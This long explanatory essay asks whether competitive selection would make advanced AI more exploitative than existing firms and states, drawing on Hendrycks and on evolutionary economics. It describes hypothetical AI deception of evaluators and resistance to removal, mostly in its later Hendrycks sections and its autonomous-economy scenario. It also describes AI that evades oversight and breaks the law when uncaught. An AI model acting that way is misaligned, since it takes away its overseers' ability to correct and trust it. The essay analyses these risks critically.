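# Would Competition Make Advanced AI More Exploitative and Dangerous Than Existing Institutions?

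## What would it mean for competition to make AI exploitative?

According to the theory of natural selection, the make-up of a population changes when its members differ and some kinds leave more copies than others, whether or not anyone planned the change. Biologists developed the theory for living things, economists later applied it to firms, and researchers have since applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), the source of much of the current discussion, argues that competition among companies and militaries could spread AI systems that gain at people's expense.

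The main comparison is between advanced AI, meaning systems that could handle money and make large decisions with little human oversight, and the firms, states and markets that hold most power now. These institutions already harm people for gain. Hendrycks himself compares competition among AIs to a free market, where intense competition can produce very successful companies that also pollute or treat their workers poorly. So to be worse than existing institutions, advanced AI would have to exploit people more, or in ways that are harder to stop.

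A secondary comparison is with the AI systems now in use, such as chatbots and AI agents (systems that take several steps to complete a task, often using software tools). The two comparisons can give different answers, since a future system might be far more exploitative than today's chatbots and still do less damage than a badly run chemical company. AI systems and existing institutions also overlap, because firms and states run most AI systems. If a company's AI sales agent cheats customers, the company is cheating them too, so the fair way to measure what AI adds is to compare the result with what the same company would have done with human staff.

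### Exploitation and how it arises

Exploitative behaviour means gaining resources or influence by imposing uncompensated losses on others. Examples include a factory that saves money by dumping waste in a river and an AI agent that earns commission by selling insurance its customers can never claim on. The boundary is not sharp, but the term excludes the loss a shop causes by drawing customers away from a more expensive rival, because counting it would make every successful business exploitative.

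Hendrycks uses a broader word, "selfish", for behaviour that spreads an AI system or its influence at people's expense. By his definition, an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish. It need not be exploitative in the narrower sense, since a machine that does a job more cheaply is more like the cheaper shop than the polluting factory. Neither word implies a hostile motive. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that bears no malice towards the ant it infects but makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats it and becomes the fluke's next host.

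An AI system can become exploitative in several ways, which call for different remedies. Sometimes a person designs the harm, as when a fraudster builds a system to trick pensioners. Sometimes the harm is a means to a goal, as when a company tells an agent to raise profits and the agent does so by hiding a fee, though nobody asked it to hide one.

Harm can also spread because people copy the system that causes it. A company might try out twenty versions of a sales agent, one of which words its offers in a way that makes customers misjudge the price. That version brings in the most revenue, which is all the company looks at, so the company replaces the other nineteen with copies of it. No designer wanted the misleading wording, and the version that used it had the same instructions about profit as the rest. Prosecution may stop the fraudster, and a better instruction may stop the hidden fee,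 but repairing one misleading sales agent does little if the company keeps choosing versions by revenue alone. The evolutionary argument is about this copying, although real cases will mix these routes, since a scam that someone designed can also spread by imitation.

### The conditions for selection

The usual statement of what selection requires comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles: individuals differ; different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates; and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who do so as well.

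The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith later corrected the wording on heredity. What has to be heritable, as Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out, is the trait. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller on average even if height makes no difference to anyone's reproduction from then on. The resemblance need not be close either. It is enough that parent and offspring are more alike than two individuals picked at random from different generations. With that repair, the conditions are:

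- **Variation:** members of the population differ in some trait.
- **Heredity:** copies tend to resemble what they came from.
- **Unequal copying:** members with the trait leave more copies, or fewer, than members without it.

Nothing in this list requires genes. Lewontin noted that cultural inheritance would work as well as any other kind, and that resources need not be scarce. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster.

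Short-video apps show the conditions at work among firms. Social media companies differed in how they presented video, some formats held users' attention better, and rivals adopted the successful ones. Hendrycks cites competitors that imitated TikTok and pushed addictive short clips onto their own users. The theory requires only that business practices spread in this way, not that the companies themselves reproduce.

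The clearest record of descent among AI systems comes from Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models and build on each other's. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models there and traced which ones derived from which. One IBM language model had 146 derivatives. Only two of its eighteen direct descendants had descendants of their own, so the models were copied unequally. Models from the same family also resembled each other more than random pairs did.

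The traits in that study came from each model's published description, such as its licence, languages and task, so the study shows that models inherit traits but not that they inherit harmful conduct. Models derived from the same parent were on average more like each other than like the parent, which is unusual by biological standards and suggests that developers tend to alter models in the same direction. Selection can operate on directed changes, as Godfrey-Smith says, but it may then explain less of the result, because a trait can become common when people keep adding it as well as when systems that have it leave more copies.

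The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, keeps these two causes apart. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, sets it out before building his own model of AI systems that design their successors. In words:

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with relative fitness + average change in the trait during copying

The covariance term measures selection and is positive when members with more of the trait leave more copies than average. The other term covers any change in the trait between parent and copy, including deliberate edits by developers.

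### Why intention is unnecessary and environment matters

Fitness measures how fast a variant multiplies, or how long it stays in use, compared with its rivals in a given environment. A variant's advantage can depend heavily on that environment. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which an enzyme copied strands of RNA, a molecule related to DNA. One mutant strand resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. Without it, both doubled every minute, so the mutation gave no advantage.

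Something similar happens with AI agents. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, set up populations of twenty agents that answered arithmetic problems for pay. All ran on the same large language model (LLM) and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with one whose prompt was an altered copy of a profitable agent's. One market fined agents for wrong answers. The other paid for any answer but charged agents for each token, or fragment of text, they produced. Accuracy started at 37% in both markets. After 25 rounds, it was 94% in the market with fines and 10% in the one with token charges, where prompts telling the agent to skip its working had become dominant.

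None of these agents knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so none could have been scheming. The experiment is very artificial, with one model and one kind of task, but it shows that a population of AI agents can drift towards giving useless answers for money without any agent aiming to. The payment rule determined which way the population drifted.

Outside the laboratory, an AI system's environment consists largely of people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) observes that the choices of developers, consumers and regulators influence which models spread or disappear. It also distinguishes selection pressure from competitive pressure, which can exist where nothing adapts. Two chess programs, for example, can compete for years without either changing. Competition changes AI systems only when its results affect which systems people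 keep, copy or modify.

The theory can still apply to AI when humans choose which systems spread. Godfrey-Smith gives the distinction between natural and artificial selection no theoretical importance within biology, and the conditions above hold in a dog breeder's kennel as well as in a forest. Human control affects which traits spread, so it is central to whether the outcome is harmful.

### A worked example

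Small advantages in growth compound. If 10 of 1,000 AI systems (1%) are exploitative, and their number increases by 10% a round while the number of others increases by 5%, the exploitative share rises every round.

| Round | Exploitative systems | Other systems | Exploitative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| 50 | about 1,200 | about 11,400 | 9% |
| 100 | about 138,000 | about 130,000 | 51% |
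| 150 | about 16 million | about 1.5 million | 92% |
| 200 | about 1.9 billion | about 17 million | 99% |

The formula is simplest in terms of odds, the number of exploitative systems divided by the number of others:

odds after t rounds = starting odds × (1.10 / 1.05)^t

The starting odds are 10 to 990, or 1/99. Each round multiplies them by about 1.048, so after 100 rounds they are about 1.06. The share is the odds divided by one plus the odds, or 51%. Biologists use the same formula in laboratory work, for instance in *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution*, a study of two bacterial strains competing inside insect cells.

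The other systems in this example grow at 5% throughout and still end up as 1% of the total. The exploitative share rises by only 0.05 percentage points in the first round, because there are so few exploitative systems to multiply, but by more than a point each round as it nears 50%. Someone watching only the first thirty rounds would see the share rise from 1% to about 4% and might reasonably think the change unimportant.

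These results depend on assumptions that real AI systems may not meet: growth rates stay fixed, every copy keeps its parent's type, nobody removes or repairs exploitative systems, and chance has no effect. Removing exploitative systems can reverse the result, and with ten systems at the start, bad luck could wipe out the exploitative kind. A "round" has no set length and might be a day or a year. With a smaller advantage, such as 6% growth instead of 10%, exploitative systems would take about 485 rounds to reach half the population.

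The formula also assumes, as *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* explains, that selection does not depend on how crowded the population is and that the types do not affect each other's growth. These are strange assumptions for AI systems that exploit other AI systems, because exploiters run short of victims as they become common, and their advantage should shrink. The assumptions are easier to accept if the losses fall on outsiders, such as customers or the public, though cheated customers also learn to go elsewhere. The example shows how a steady advantage would add up, but whether exploitation brings one is an empirical question.

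### The argument in five premises

The case that competition would make advanced AI more exploitative and dangerous than existing institutions needs all of the following:

1. AI systems vary, and some leave more copies than others.
2. Exploiting others raises the number of copies a system leaves.
3. Copies inherit the exploitative trait.
4. People do not correct the trait in time.
5. The outcome is worse than what firms, states and markets already do.

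The family trees on Hugging Face make it easy to accept that some models are copied more than others. Anything stored in a model's parameters or prompt can plausibly be inherited, since copying a file copies whatever is in it. The claim that exploitation helps an AI system get copied is more disputed. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values (2026)* argues that people select AI for being useful, which pushes it towards pleasing its users and away from dominating them. It warns of flattery that confirms people in unrealistic beliefs. Selection may also leave a mixture of behaviours. In the mathematical model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI (2026)*, combining behaviour that benefits people with behaviour that serves the AI system can achieve greater long-run growth than either alone.

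Human control over copying does not guarantee that people get what they want from it. In Harris's model, people set each AI system's fitness by deciding how much computing power its descendants receive. If deceiving the human evaluators raises a system's fitness, as real ability does, then the evaluators are choosing on a flawed measure, and selection increases both ability and deception.

Even if the first four premises are all true, they show only that exploitative AI systems become more common, not that they do more harm than existing institutions. The share of a population that has a trait doesn't determine how much damage each member does. For example, 99 per cent of AI shopping agents might overcharge by a penny, while a single firm poisons a town's water. Harris makes this point formally. On his assumptions, fitness climbs to the highest level the systems can reach. If the benefit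 to people is correlated with fitness and cannot fall below some floor, it settles at the level that maximum fitness predicts. Without a floor, catastrophe is possible even though fitness climbs in the same way.

The first four premises also describe firms. Firms vary, profitable practices spread by imitation, some of those practices exploit people, and regulators are often late. Because these premises apply equally to firms and AI systems, they cannot show that AI would be worse. Supporting the fifth premise requires a difference between AI systems and existing institutions, such as how quickly they multiply, how much a single one can do, or how easily people can shut them down. The fifth premise could also be true if the second were false. If a government deliberately built an AI system to oppress its population, the result might be worse than anything existing institutions do, without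 selection having played any part.

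## When do exploitative organisations outcompete others?

Firms and states have competed for centuries, so they provide the longest record of whether exploiting others helps an organisation spread. Several theories apply Lewontin's conditions, or something close to them, to human institutions. Most are meant to explain profit, size or survival, and few address exploitation directly.

### Firms

Economists usually assume that firms know how to maximise profit. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) argues that the future is too uncertain for firms to do this, and that economics can manage without the assumption. A firm that makes a profit survives and one that makes losses disappears, however it makes its decisions. It does not need the highest possible profit. It only has to do better than its actual rivals, which may also fall short of that maximum.

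Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the travellers on that road are still moving. An onlooker might credit them with foresight.

In this account, firms vary in how they do business. They copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as their mark-ups or advertising policies, and firms whose practices lose money go out of business. Imitators often can't tell which practice caused the success, so their copies are imperfect. Sometimes a flawed copy works better than the original, and other firms then copy the flawed version.

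An industry can change in this way even if no firm in it does. Suppose wages rise and every employer keeps the same workforce. The average firm may still end up using less labour, because firms that already used little have lower costs and are more likely to survive. The same reasoning applies to exploitation, though Alchian does not discuss it. If nobody punishes firms for dumping waste, money saved by dumping helps a firm survive as much as the same amount saved by a better machine. An industry can therefore become dirtier even if no clean firm starts to pollute.

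The economist Sidney Winter objected that Alchian had not explained how a successful practice lasts inside a firm or passes to others. Nelson and Winter (1982) answered this in *An evolutionary theory of economic change* with the idea of the routine, a firm's regular way of doing something, such as setting prices or training staff. Routines vary between firms, and they persist because they rely largely on unwritten know-how, which also makes them hard for rivals to copy exactly. In the book's models, profitable firms invest and grow, while unprofitable ones shrink and search for better routines. A routine therefore becomes more common mainly because the firm using it grows.

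Sociologists have put more weight on the founding and failure of organisations. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), Hannan and Freeman proposed selection as an alternative to the prevailing view that organisations adapt to their surroundings. They thought internal politics, legal barriers and money already sunk in buildings and equipment strongly limited organisations' ability to change. On this view, the variation is between forms of organisation, founders copy existing forms, and failure removes the forms that no longer suit the environment. A lender that lives on hidden charges may be unable to turn itself into an ordinary bank. Persuading it to reform would then achieve little, but a law against the charges might put it out of business.

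### States

Exploitation is central to the best-known account of how competition selects among states, Tilly's *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985). Tilly compares European rulers to racketeers, who create a threat and then charge for reducing it. A king who provokes a war and taxes his subjects for their defence fits this definition.

Tilly takes the economics from the historian Frederic Lane. Suppose a prince can hold off foreign enemies and keep his subjects in line for 50 million pounds, but collects 75 million in taxes to do it. Lane called the extra 25 million "tribute". If one of the prince's merchants pays 10 pounds towards this protection while a foreign competitor pays 15 to his own prince, the merchant has a 5-pound advantage in world markets. So a ruler can overcharge the country as a whole while some subjects still profit and want the arrangement to continue.

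States varied in how much money and how many soldiers they could raise. Rulers copied what worked elsewhere, as Peter the Great did when he rebuilt Russia on Dutch models. Conquest eliminated losing states, as did the peace conferences where the survivors redrew borders. According to Tilly, each large war generally left fewer states than had entered it, and before the twentieth century any state that neglected war was likely to disappear. Taxes also rose during wars and generally stayed above their prewar level afterwards. British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income during the Napoleonic Wars.

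In an earlier book, *The Formation of National States in Western Europe* (1975), Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. We would expect such a fall if war kept removing states, but the count does not show which states disappeared or why. Tilly also admits that his 1985 essay offers few illustrations and no real evidence.

*The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016) tests the war account on data covering all European states between 1100 and 1790. It finds that small states were more likely to survive than large ones. If war selected the winners, large states should have lasted longer, because they had more men to conscript and more people to tax. The typical state also stayed small while artillery and bigger armies were supposed to be making small states unworkable. Small states survived partly because a rich city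 could hire an army for the season. In the fifteenth century, Venice's revenue was 60% higher than France's.

These results depend on what counts as a state. The study includes free cities such as Lübeck once they could collect their own taxes, but a stricter definition would leave them out. If the study is right, though, much of the fall in Tilly's count probably came after 1790, first when Napoleon redrew the map of Germany and later when nationalists unified Germany and Italy.

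Other work reaches similar conclusions. A post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations, argues that most early modern rulers found it harder to get people to cooperate than to coerce them, and that cities formed leagues to pool their resources for defence. Karaman and Pamuk, in *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe*, note that some states gained control of taxation and grew stronger while others' revenues stagnated or fell. Military competition evidently did not push every state towards one form.

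The small survivors were not necessarily harmless. Lane, who specialised in Venice, allowed that governments could help their merchants by attacking the merchants' competitors. The evidence against the war account shows that size was less useful than Tilly's argument implies, but it doesn't show that exploitation was less useful too.

In Tilly's account, resistance limited exploitation. When subjects fought back hard enough, rulers conceded courts, representative assemblies and guarantees of rights, which also restricted later rulers. Many states that became independent in the twentieth century never had this struggle, because foreign powers supplied their weapons and guaranteed their borders, so their armies needed less from the population and had less reason to bargain with it.

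### Leaders

People also compete inside organisations over who runs them. Robert Michels, a sociologist and former member of the German Social Democratic Party, studied socialist parties in *Political Parties* (1911) because they were committed to democracy. He found that a small group ran each of them anyway. A mass party can't take every decision in a meeting, so it appoints officials. The officials gain expertise and control of the party's newspapers and funds, while most members have neither the time nor the wish to challenge them. Michels concluded that a few people come to rule any large organisation, and he called this the iron law of oligarchy.

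Michels's theory can be read as one of selection within a single organisation over time. Candidates for office vary, winners pass on their positions and methods to successors they have helped to choose, and challengers are defeated or absorbed into the leadership. Michels did not show that oligarchic parties drive out democratic ones. His law also has exceptions. *Union Democracy* (Lipset, Trow and Coleman, 1956) describes the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union whose two internal parties regularly voted each other out. And an oligarchy need not exploit anyone, since entrenched leaders may still serve their members well.

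Psychology offers better evidence on whether callous people become leaders. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined the results of 92 samples that measured psychopathic traits, such as boldness, callousness and poor self-control. These traits vary by degree among ordinary people, and the studies did not require a clinical diagnosis. People with more of these traits were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective once they had. They also scored lower on inspiring and supporting their staff, a somewhat stronger relationship. Others tended to tolerate or even reward such traits in men but penalise them in women.

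The link between psychopathic traits and becoming a leader is too weak to support the popular idea that psychopaths run everything. Psychologists would call a correlation of 0.1 weak, and it would account for only 1% of the variation in who becomes a leader. Still, the results suggest that organisations choose leaders partly on qualities, perhaps confidence, that do not help them to lead, so a trait can become more common in senior ranks without benefiting the organisation.

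### A general form of the argument

*Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, collects many such cases. In each, people compete for something, such as profit, and find that they can get more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who do so pull ahead, and the others have to follow or drop out. In the end, everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody has an advantage. Arms races and advertising between rival brands both fit this description.

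One of Alexander's examples concerns a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm lowers every farm's earnings by $1. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month. The monthly profits are therefore:

- with a filter: $700 minus $1 for every unfiltered farm
- without a filter: $1,000 minus $1 for every unfiltered farm

| Farms without filters | Profit with a filter | Profit without a filter |
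|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 700 | $0 | $300 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

The first farmer to switch off his filter saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution, so he gains $299. The other 999 farms lose $1 each, which makes this exploitative even though each loss is tiny. Every other farmer has the same incentive, because switching off gains him $299 however many others have already done it. If they all switch off their filters, each earns nothing instead of $700.

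By Alchian's test, the farms that keep their filters are in no danger at first, because they still make a profit. For most of the decline, dirty farming spreads only by imitation. Once more than 700 farms have switched off their filters, the rest start to make losses and go bankrupt. Alexander adds that a voluntary pact would fail as the filters did, because any one farmer could gain by breaking it.

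Alexander also gives four reasons why the world is not like this everywhere. Sometimes people have resources to spare, so they can keep their values. Physical limits prevent some sacrifices. For example, an employer cannot work people around the clock because they would collapse. Competitors often have to please the customers or voters they compete for. And people can coordinate, through governments or custom, to stop each other from cheating.

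The fish farm example is also designed to make cooperation hard. The farms are numerous and identical, they share one lake, and the farmers cannot punish each other. Real fishers often do better. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described a fishery at Alanya in Turkey where about a hundred fishers listed the good fishing spots, drew lots for them and moved along one place each day. They had the same temptation to cheat as the fish farmers, but they were few enough to notice who was cheating. Anyone who had drawn a good spot also had a strong reason to chase off an intruder, so enforcement took little effort.

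### Where selection among organisations is weak

All these accounts depend on competition continuing to separate organisations by what they do, which it often does badly, partly because of luck. Alchian borrows a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would still be going after a thousand years. These games last so long through luck alone, so a firm that has survived for a century while underpaying its workers may owe none of its survival to the underpayment. Finding out would require knowing how many similar firms started and how many failed.

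Outside support weakens selection further. Tilly himself describes states that could neglect war and still survive in the twentieth century because a superpower armed them. Governments similarly weaken selection among firms when they rescue failing banks or airlines.

Copying is unreliable too. General Motors ran a factory jointly with Toyota in California from 1984 but still took many years to reproduce Toyota's methods in its other plants. Unreliable copying limits the spread of good practices as much as bad ones, and possibly more, because a production system depends on the habits of thousands of people, while any competitor can see a hidden fee on a bill and add one to its own. If exploitative practices are often simpler, poor copying may give them a competitive advantage.

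Even where selection works as Alchian described, it need not favour the most profitable behaviour. Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that standard economic models assume firms maximise profits with full knowledge, and that many economists have relied on competition to justify this assumption. They had tested that justification with a model in an earlier paper, *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002). Profit-maximising firms won when firms could grow only by reinvesting their own earnings, but sometimes failed to win when firms could also raise money from investors. A firm that impresses investors can expand while losing money, and may drive out a more profitable rival that investors have overlooked.

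A risky strategy can also have the highest average profit and still ruin most of those who use it. Suppose a repeated bet doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it otherwise. Betting everything each time has the highest average return, 20% a round, but after ten rounds 99.4% of the people who bet this way have nothing. Someone who bets a fifth of his money each time has an average return of only 4% a round, but his money typically grows by about 2% a round and he never goes broke. Large frauds are similar to betting everything, in that they may bring in more than honest trade on average and still ruin almost everyone who keeps committing them.

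### How competition can favour cooperation

The simplest check on exploitation is that victims remember who cheated them. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, Resnick and colleagues (2006) arranged for an established dealer to sell matching lots of old postcards under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers paid 8.1% more when they could see his record. A seller with a good name therefore has something to lose by cheating, but only if buyers find out and he plans to stay in business.

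Courts can restrain firms when concern for reputation doesn't, for instance when a factory harms neighbours who were never its customers. They also let honest firms compete on equal terms, because a rival cannot keep what it saves by breaking the law.

Competition between groups is a less obvious source of cooperation. Suppose two firms have 100 employees each. Firm A has 80 cooperators and 20 cheats, while firm B has 20 cooperators and 80 cheats. Each firm grows in proportion to how much its staff cooperate. In one round, the number of cheats rises by 80% in firm A and by 20% in firm B. Helping others puts cooperators at a disadvantage, so their growth rate is 20 percentage points lower than that of cheats in the same firm.

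| | Cooperators | Cheats | Cooperators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, start | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Firm A, after one round | 128 | 36 | 78% |
| Firm B, start | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Firm B, after one round | 20 | 96 | 17% |
| Both firms, start | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Both firms, after one round | 148 | 132 | 53% |

Cheats do better than cooperators within each firm, yet cooperators become more common overall because the firm with more of them grows faster. This lasts only if something keeps the two firms different, since the share of cheats in firm A rises every round and they would otherwise eventually replace its cooperators.

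Culture can keep neighbouring human groups different for a long time, even when people move between them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *Cultural Group Selection, Coevolutionary Processes and Large-Scale Cooperation* (2004) that this happens because newcomers tend to adopt local customs and communities punish those who don't. Groups with more cooperative customs then spread by winning wars, attracting migrants or being copied.

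*The Origins of Human Prosociality* (François, Fujiwara and van Ypersele, 2018) found that people whose firms faced more competition were more trusting. Trust also rose when people moved to more competitive industries and when experimenters put volunteers into groups that had to compete. Because the experimenters assigned people to groups, the experimental result was not simply due to trusting people choosing competitive jobs. This is limited evidence that competition discourages exploitation, because trust is only one part of cooperation, and employees who trust one another can still work together effectively to exploit customers, for example by selling them bad mortgages.

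War may have had the same effect on a larger scale. *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013), by Peter Turchin and colleagues, simulated Africa and Eurasia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. In the model, institutions that help large societies cooperate take resources to maintain and tend to decay, but they survive where fighting is intense because societies that have them win. The model accounted for 65% of the variation in where large states actually appeared. That is a good fit for a simple model, although other causes could produce a similar map.

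Turchin and Tilly describe the same kind of wars of conquest. A society that cooperates well can raise a bigger army and take more from its neighbours, so selection between groups can favour both kindness to members and cruelty to outsiders. Such selection reduces exploitation overall only if the victims are inside the group or are people whose cooperation the group needs.

### When exploitation pays

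An organisation gains by exploiting others when:

gain > (chance of punishment × penalty) + value of the trade and cooperation it loses

On Alexander's lake, every term on the right-hand side is zero and the gain is $299 a month, so switching off the filter always pays. A fine could change that, but it would have to exceed $2,990 if inspectors catch one offender in ten each month. With a hundred fishers watching each other, as at Alanya, the chance of getting caught is much higher, so a smaller penalty is enough.

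The right-hand side is also small when the organisation does not need its victims. A factory that pollutes a river does not depend on the people downstream the way a shop depends on returning customers. Rulers who depended on their subjects for money had to make concessions that rulers funded by a foreign patron could avoid. It is also safer to impose small losses on many people than a large loss on one person, because a dollar isn't worth suing over.

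Exploitation can also benefit a manager even when it later harms the company. If a scandal causes heavy losses in five years' time, a manager who collects a bonus this year and leaves the next does not share them. Exploitative practices can also spread through an industry before the first firm gets caught, particularly if they are easy to copy.

More competition can make exploitation more or less common, depending on what buyers can see. Suppose one hotel advertises a room for £100 with no extras. Another advertises £80 and adds a £25 charge at the desk. Travellers who compare advertised prices choose the second hotel and pay £105, and the more closely they compare, the more business the honest hotel loses. If the law makes both hotels advertise the full price, the same travellers choose the £100 room.

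## Why might competition favour AI systems that take resources and influence?

An organisation gains most from exploitation when it can expect to escape punishment and does not need its victims. Hendrycks expects both conditions to hold for advanced AI systems in their dealings with people. He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become the main influence on what AI systems are like because competition weakens the safety measures people would otherwise apply. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

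The argument depends on there being many AI systems. Hendrycks imagines a single trustworthy laboratory that discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it cheaply enough to deter others from building their own. Its researchers' intentions would then determine what AI is like, and selection would have little variation to act on. He thinks this scenario is very unlikely. If some developers build AI systems that put people first, he expects others to outcompete them with systems that don't.

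### What "selfish" covers

Hendrycks measures selfishness by how much a behaviour helps information spread. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual but selfish by this measure, because it saves relatives that carry much of the same genetic information. An AI system that helped other AIs at people's expense would count as selfish for the same reason. Selfishness in this sense does not always involve self-preservation or hoarding power. A system that shut itself down so that a hundred copies could keep running would also count as selfish, because its information would still spread.

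His examples include a companion so charming that its users protest when anyone tries to remove it, and a system that helps engineers build AI that performs better but is harder to understand. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) repeats many of these examples in a shorter version of the argument.

Such a broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach. If a machine that does a clerk's job more cheaply counts as selfish, then selfish AI is already spreading, and few people would deny that more is coming. That doesn't mean AI systems that lie or resist being switched off will spread too, since employers who want cheap labour have no obvious reason to want a system that deceives them.

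### How AI could meet the conditions

Hendrycks expects AI systems to vary because users with different needs, such as an army and an advertising agency, will want different systems, and because a group of varied models usually gives more accurate answers than one model alone. Models also inherit traits from earlier ones when developers copy them, adjust them or train new models to imitate them. Even a model trained from scratch usually reuses earlier designs and data.

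That leaves unequal copying. He suggests several traits that could help a system spread, including being useful, though appearing useful may work as well when users can't check the answers. Another is being difficult to switch off. If a company has built its daily operations around one of its two AI systems, it will find the other much easier to drop. A system can survive this way without any cunning, as old payroll software does in many companies.

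He also compares an agent that never breaks the law with one that only avoids getting caught. The second can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable and safe, so it should do at least as well and sometimes better.

This holds only if everyone treats the two agents the same. Extra options, such as being able to lie, can be a disadvantage when other people know about them. A supplier might offer better terms to a buyer whose agent cannot lie, much as eBay customers paid more to a seller with a good record. Weak scruples therefore help most where customers and regulators cannot tell the agents apart.

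### Why firms and armies would hand over decisions

Hendrycks compares companies that refuse to use AI to a clothing manufacturer that insists on manual looms. Supervision also costs money. If a person has checked an AI system's advertisements for a year without finding a mistake, the company will be tempted to stop checking and to replace its detailed instructions with a general request for a new campaign. To carry out such requests, the system may need a bank account and the power to hire staff.

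Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Ford Pinto as a precedent for cutting corners. Ford was losing sales to imported cars and planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months. The car went on sale with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. The case supports the claim that competition can make a firm careless, though a jury held Ford liable.

They also argue that people have only nominal influence over which AI systems spread, because anyone who selects for safety at the expense of performance will fall behind. Their example is OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and in 2019 adopted a structure that allowed limited profits, to raise the money it needed to keep up with richer rivals. Safety-minded staff then left to found Anthropic, which also came to believe that it had to sell products. These cases show that competition changed how two developers were organised and funded,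 but not that either selected a model for being deceptive.

Speed gives armies another reason to delegate. If one side's weapons react in seconds, the other side is at a disadvantage if an officer needs ten minutes to approve a response. Hendrycks and colleagues think a rational leader might automate weapons despite a 10% chance of losing control of them, which could mean human extinction, if not automating meant a 99% chance of losing the war.

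Whether that is rational depends on how bad defeat is. Suppose automation guarantees victory unless control fails. A leader who weighs each outcome by its probability should then automate only if:

0.10 × badness of extinction < 0.99 × badness of defeat

Extinction would have to be less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat. Most people would consider it far worse than that, so the example best fits leaders who regard defeat as the end of everything they care about. If both sides automate, there is a 19% chance that at least one loses control, assuming the failures are independent. Both sides may also be no closer to winning.

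### A scenario: the autonomous economy

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which these pressures combine. People start by letting AI systems draft their emails. The systems do it well, so companies give them more work with less supervision, then automate whole departments, and competitors do the same to keep up.

Selection among AI systems has already begun. Companies make more copies of the systems that perform best, and in doing so they also copy any deception or self-preservation that contributed to the performance. AI systems that form personal relationships with people also spread widely and become hard to remove.

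As AI systems take more decisions, they increasingly deal with one another. Business becomes too fast for people to follow, which gives companies another reason to leave it to AI. People stop learning how to run things themselves, and some begin to argue that AI systems have rights, so switching them off is no longer simple. Competition among the systems continues to favour selfish behaviour, but few people are still watching them. If the systems then cause serious harm, nobody can stop them.

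Much of the story is about people's dependence on AI. The early steps require only that companies copy each other's successful methods, as Alchian described, and this could leave people helpless even if every AI system were honest. Selection on the AI systems themselves explains why they might be dangerous once people depend on them. This part holds only if deception helps a system perform well, or at least appear to, a condition made explicit in the story. The story does not include a competing company that profits by detecting deceptive systems.

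### Why human altruism might not carry over

Natural selection also produced vampire bats that share food and people who help strangers. Hendrycks reviews the usual explanations for such behaviour and argues that most would not apply between AI and people.

People often help those who can return the favour or whose good opinion is worth having. Hendrycks expects these incentives to restrain AI systems only while people have something to offer them. After that, he compares the relationship to ours with ravens, which we rarely cooperate with because they can do little for us. Under the earlier condition for profitable exploitation, the value of the trade and cooperation that an AI system would lose by exploiting people would then fall towards zero.

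Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, because the abler side gains by concentrating on what it does best. But this does not guarantee that people would earn enough to live on, and an AI system that can run more copies of itself may prefer to do that instead of trading with people. The argument from trade is stronger while people own the computers and power stations, since an AI system would then need people for more than their labour.

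Animals also help their relatives. Biologists usually express the condition as Hamilton's rule, by which selection favours helping when:

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

Kin selection favours helping a relative when the relative's gain, multiplied by relatedness, is greater than the helper's loss. Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5, so selection favours losing 1 to help a sibling gain 3, since 0.5 × 3 is more than 1. With a relatedness of zero, no gain is large enough. Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version. People and AI systems are not kin, so kin selection would not favour AI systems that help people. Identical copies of a model would have a relatedness of 1, so they might help each other in ways that harm people.

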